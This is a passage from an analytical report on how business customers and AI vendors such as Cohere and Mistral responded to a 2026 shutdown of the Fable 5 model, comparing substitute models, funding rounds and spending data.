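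Command A+ was easier to run than Mistral Medium 3.5 and had simpler licence terms. Medium 3.5 uses all its parameters for every token, so it needs about five times as much computation per token as Command A+. LabIndex's *Mistral Medium 3.5* says it runs on four chips. Its licence makes exceptions for companies with large revenue, so a big bank would have to check whether it needed a separate agreement. Mistral's older Large 3 has the same Apache 2.0 licence as Command A+, but it has 675 billion parameters, according to AI Tech Connect's *Mistral Large 3 Tops an Open Leaderboard as the EU Option* (2026).

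Mistral also did poorly when Estonian researchers tested how well 60 models filtered out Russian disinformation. Its best model came about 47th, and open-weight models did worst as a group. The result should concern governments. The Next Web noted that France had pledged to give every civil servant an assistant based on Mistral's technology.

### The best model for each kind of customer

Which substitute was best depended on which suppliers a customer would accept.

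| Suppliers the customer would accept | Best model on 12 June | Best model from 16 June |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Any outside the United States | Kimi K2.6 or DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
| Neither American nor Chinese | Mistral Medium 3.5 | Mistral Medium 3.5 |

These choices are for general use, and a particular workload could change them. GPT-5.5 was a better buy than Opus 4.8 for a customer who cared about speed or cost. GLM-5.2 had also outscored the available Claude models on Semgrep's test for one common type of security flaw.

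In the last group, Command A+ was the better choice for a policy assistant that answers from retrieved documents. The task needs little recall or coding, an invented rule could be expensive, and two chips are enough to run the model. Command A+ was also worth testing for less common European languages. A European company that wanted an agent to write code or produce finished reports should have started with Mistral.

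Once downloaded, an American open-weight model would have been as safe from recall as Command A+, so some customers may have been wrong to rule out American suppliers on that ground. This made little practical difference in June, because OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super both scored below Command A+.

### Enquiries and contracts

Cohere's "huge number of inbounds" included calls from companies and governments, and from investors looking for advice. Augure, a smaller Toronto AI company, also reported a large increase in emails and enquiries, according to BetaKit. Pineau told the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* that the phone had been "ringing constantly" and that "the pipeline is full", as quoted in osna.fm's *Anthropic US Restrictions Propel Global Demand for Non-American AI Competitors*. A sales pipeline consists of possible deals, and Pineau did not name any that had closed.

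Cohere's later results were strong, but they do not show how many of these enquiries became contracts. Dina (2026), in *‘Frontier fatalism’*, reports that Cohere's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its continuing contracts, grew by more than 165% in the twelve months to the end of September. More than eight of those months came before the shutdown. Growth was even faster in 2025, when recurring revenue rose 287%, from $62 million to $240 million, according to Sacra's *Cohere*. The annual figures therefore contain no obvious jump, though the shutdown may still have helped, because a high growth rate is harder to keep up as a company gets bigger. Sacra credits the growth to new customers and larger contracts after Cohere launched North.

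Cohere also said its number of customers had grown 20-fold in a year, to 300. That implies only about 15 a year earlier, which seems low given its revenue at the time, so Cohere may have been counting only certain kinds of contract. The customers it named include Bell, Fujitsu and Royal Bank of Canada, which were all working with it before June. It also named TD Bank and the consultancy PwC, but did not link either to the shutdown.

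In September, Cohere and the Canadian software company OpenText announced a partnership to offer AI agents to businesses. Nichols (2026), in *Cohere and OpenText partner on Canadian agentic AI stack for enterprises*, reports that a Cohere vice-president said the two companies were targeting similar customers. The partnership could help Cohere find buyers, but it is not evidence of demand.

Investors made larger commitments. On 29 October, Cohere announced the first part of a new funding round of up to C$7 billion, at roughly three times its valuation a year earlier. Pineau had hoped for such investment in June, when she said that investors might diversify and help Cohere train larger models. But the round was already under way before the shutdown. The lead investor, the German retailer Schwarz Group, had promised its money in April, when Cohere announced its merger with the German AI company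 Aleph Alpha. The shutdown may have persuaded others to join, including the Canadian government.

Mistral's position was similar. Its recurring revenue had reached $400 million in January, well above Cohere's, and in June it was reportedly discussing a funding round of about €3 billion. It had signed a five-year deal for France's nuclear operations. The Next Web reported the deal within a week of the shutdown, so the negotiations had almost certainly started before the shutdown.

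### What companies switched to, and why

Chinese models were popular before the shutdown. Gordon reported on 16 June that the four most-used models on OpenRouter the previous week came from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi. Fable 5 was still on sale for most of that week. OpenRouter's figures understate Cohere's use, because about 85% of Cohere's revenue comes from private deployments, which don't go through OpenRouter.

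The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase is the clearest example of a company that named the new models it was trying during the shutdown. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, wrote in late June that Coinbase was keeping its AI spending flat, despite rising usage, by experimenting with GLM-5.2 and Kimi 2.7. He did not say that either model had replaced Fable 5.

The Information did find developers who attributed the interest in open models to the shutdown. They said they had built apps on closed models such as Fable 5, only to lose access soon after release. The article doesn't name these developers, and it also cites rising costs as a reason for the interest.

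Harvey, which makes AI software for law firms, had a clearer financial motive. Its president, Gabe Pereyra, said the company had expected the cost of tokens to halve every six months, but that its costs had risen sharply as it moved from chat to agents. So Harvey tested a system in which the older GLM-5.1 did most of the work and Opus 4.7 advised it on high-stakes tasks. Harvey reported that this was cheaper and better than using Opus for everything. Both models predate Fable 5, so the shutdown was probably not the reason for the test.

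Thomson Reuters made a more definite switch in August, when it moved document-review tasks from Claude to Thomson-1, a model it had developed from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Joel Hron, Thomson Reuters' technology chief, said companies could get useful results at lower cost by specialising an open model. Cohere wanted this kind of document work, but Thomson Reuters started from a Chinese model.

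Cost therefore explains most of the moves by named companies. The shutdown gave them another reason to try open models and may have made some act sooner, but even without it, Coinbase and Harvey would have had good reason to look for cheaper models.

Spending data suggest the overall shift was small. Ramp, which manages business spending, tracks what its mostly American customers pay for AI. In July, 6.1% of those buying AI paid for platforms that serve open-weight and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January. That period includes more than five months before the shutdown. Ramp would also miss a company that ran downloaded weights on its own machines.

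### After Fable 5 returned

Anthropic's share of American businesses on Ramp rose by 1.1 percentage points in July, to 43.5%, a larger gain than OpenAI's. But American companies had less to fear from a ban on foreign users, so these figures are weak evidence of how buyers in Europe or Asia reacted.

Few businesses made Fable 5 their main model. Nolan reports that it accounted for only 6% of the tokens Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of what they spent on its models. Those figures imply they paid about twice as much per token for Fable 5 as for Anthropic's other models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was about half the price of Fable 5, made up 25% of the tokens they bought from OpenAI. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, concluded that businesses would not pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one was good enough.

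Kharazian's explanation fits the other evidence well, though some customers may also have avoided Fable 5 because they feared losing it again or because its new classifier interrupted their work more often. The explanation also supports Frosst's claim that most business work does not need the strongest model, although businesses in Ramp's data mostly bought cheaper American models instead of Cohere's.

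Open-weight models soon caught up with Fable 5, the model customers had lost. Harvey built its Tenet model by further training Moonshot's Kimi K3, and reported that Tenet outperformed both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. Those are Harvey's own results for a product it sells, but Kimi K3 had come within 3 points of Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index before Harvey trained it further.

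Closed models have kept improving, but open-weight models have stayed close on some kinds of work. DeepSeek estimated in the spring that it was three to six months behind the frontier. On the latest version of GDPval-AA, the test of finished office work, the best open-weight model is 10 points behind the leading closed one, so it would be expected to win about 49% of comparisons between the two.

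Customers who want neither an American nor a Chinese supplier now have a much better option from Mistral. Mistral (2026) says it has retired Medium 3.5 in favour of Mistral Large 4. Raschka lists Mistral Large 4 at 26 on version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index, compared with 6 for Command A+.

Cohere has concentrated on other products. The models it now marks as new are for reading and searching documents, and it has updated North. Cohere says it has also signed a letter of intent to buy Aisle, an AI security start-up. The purchase would give it expertise in finding software flaws, where it had little to offer the organisations that lost Mythos 5.
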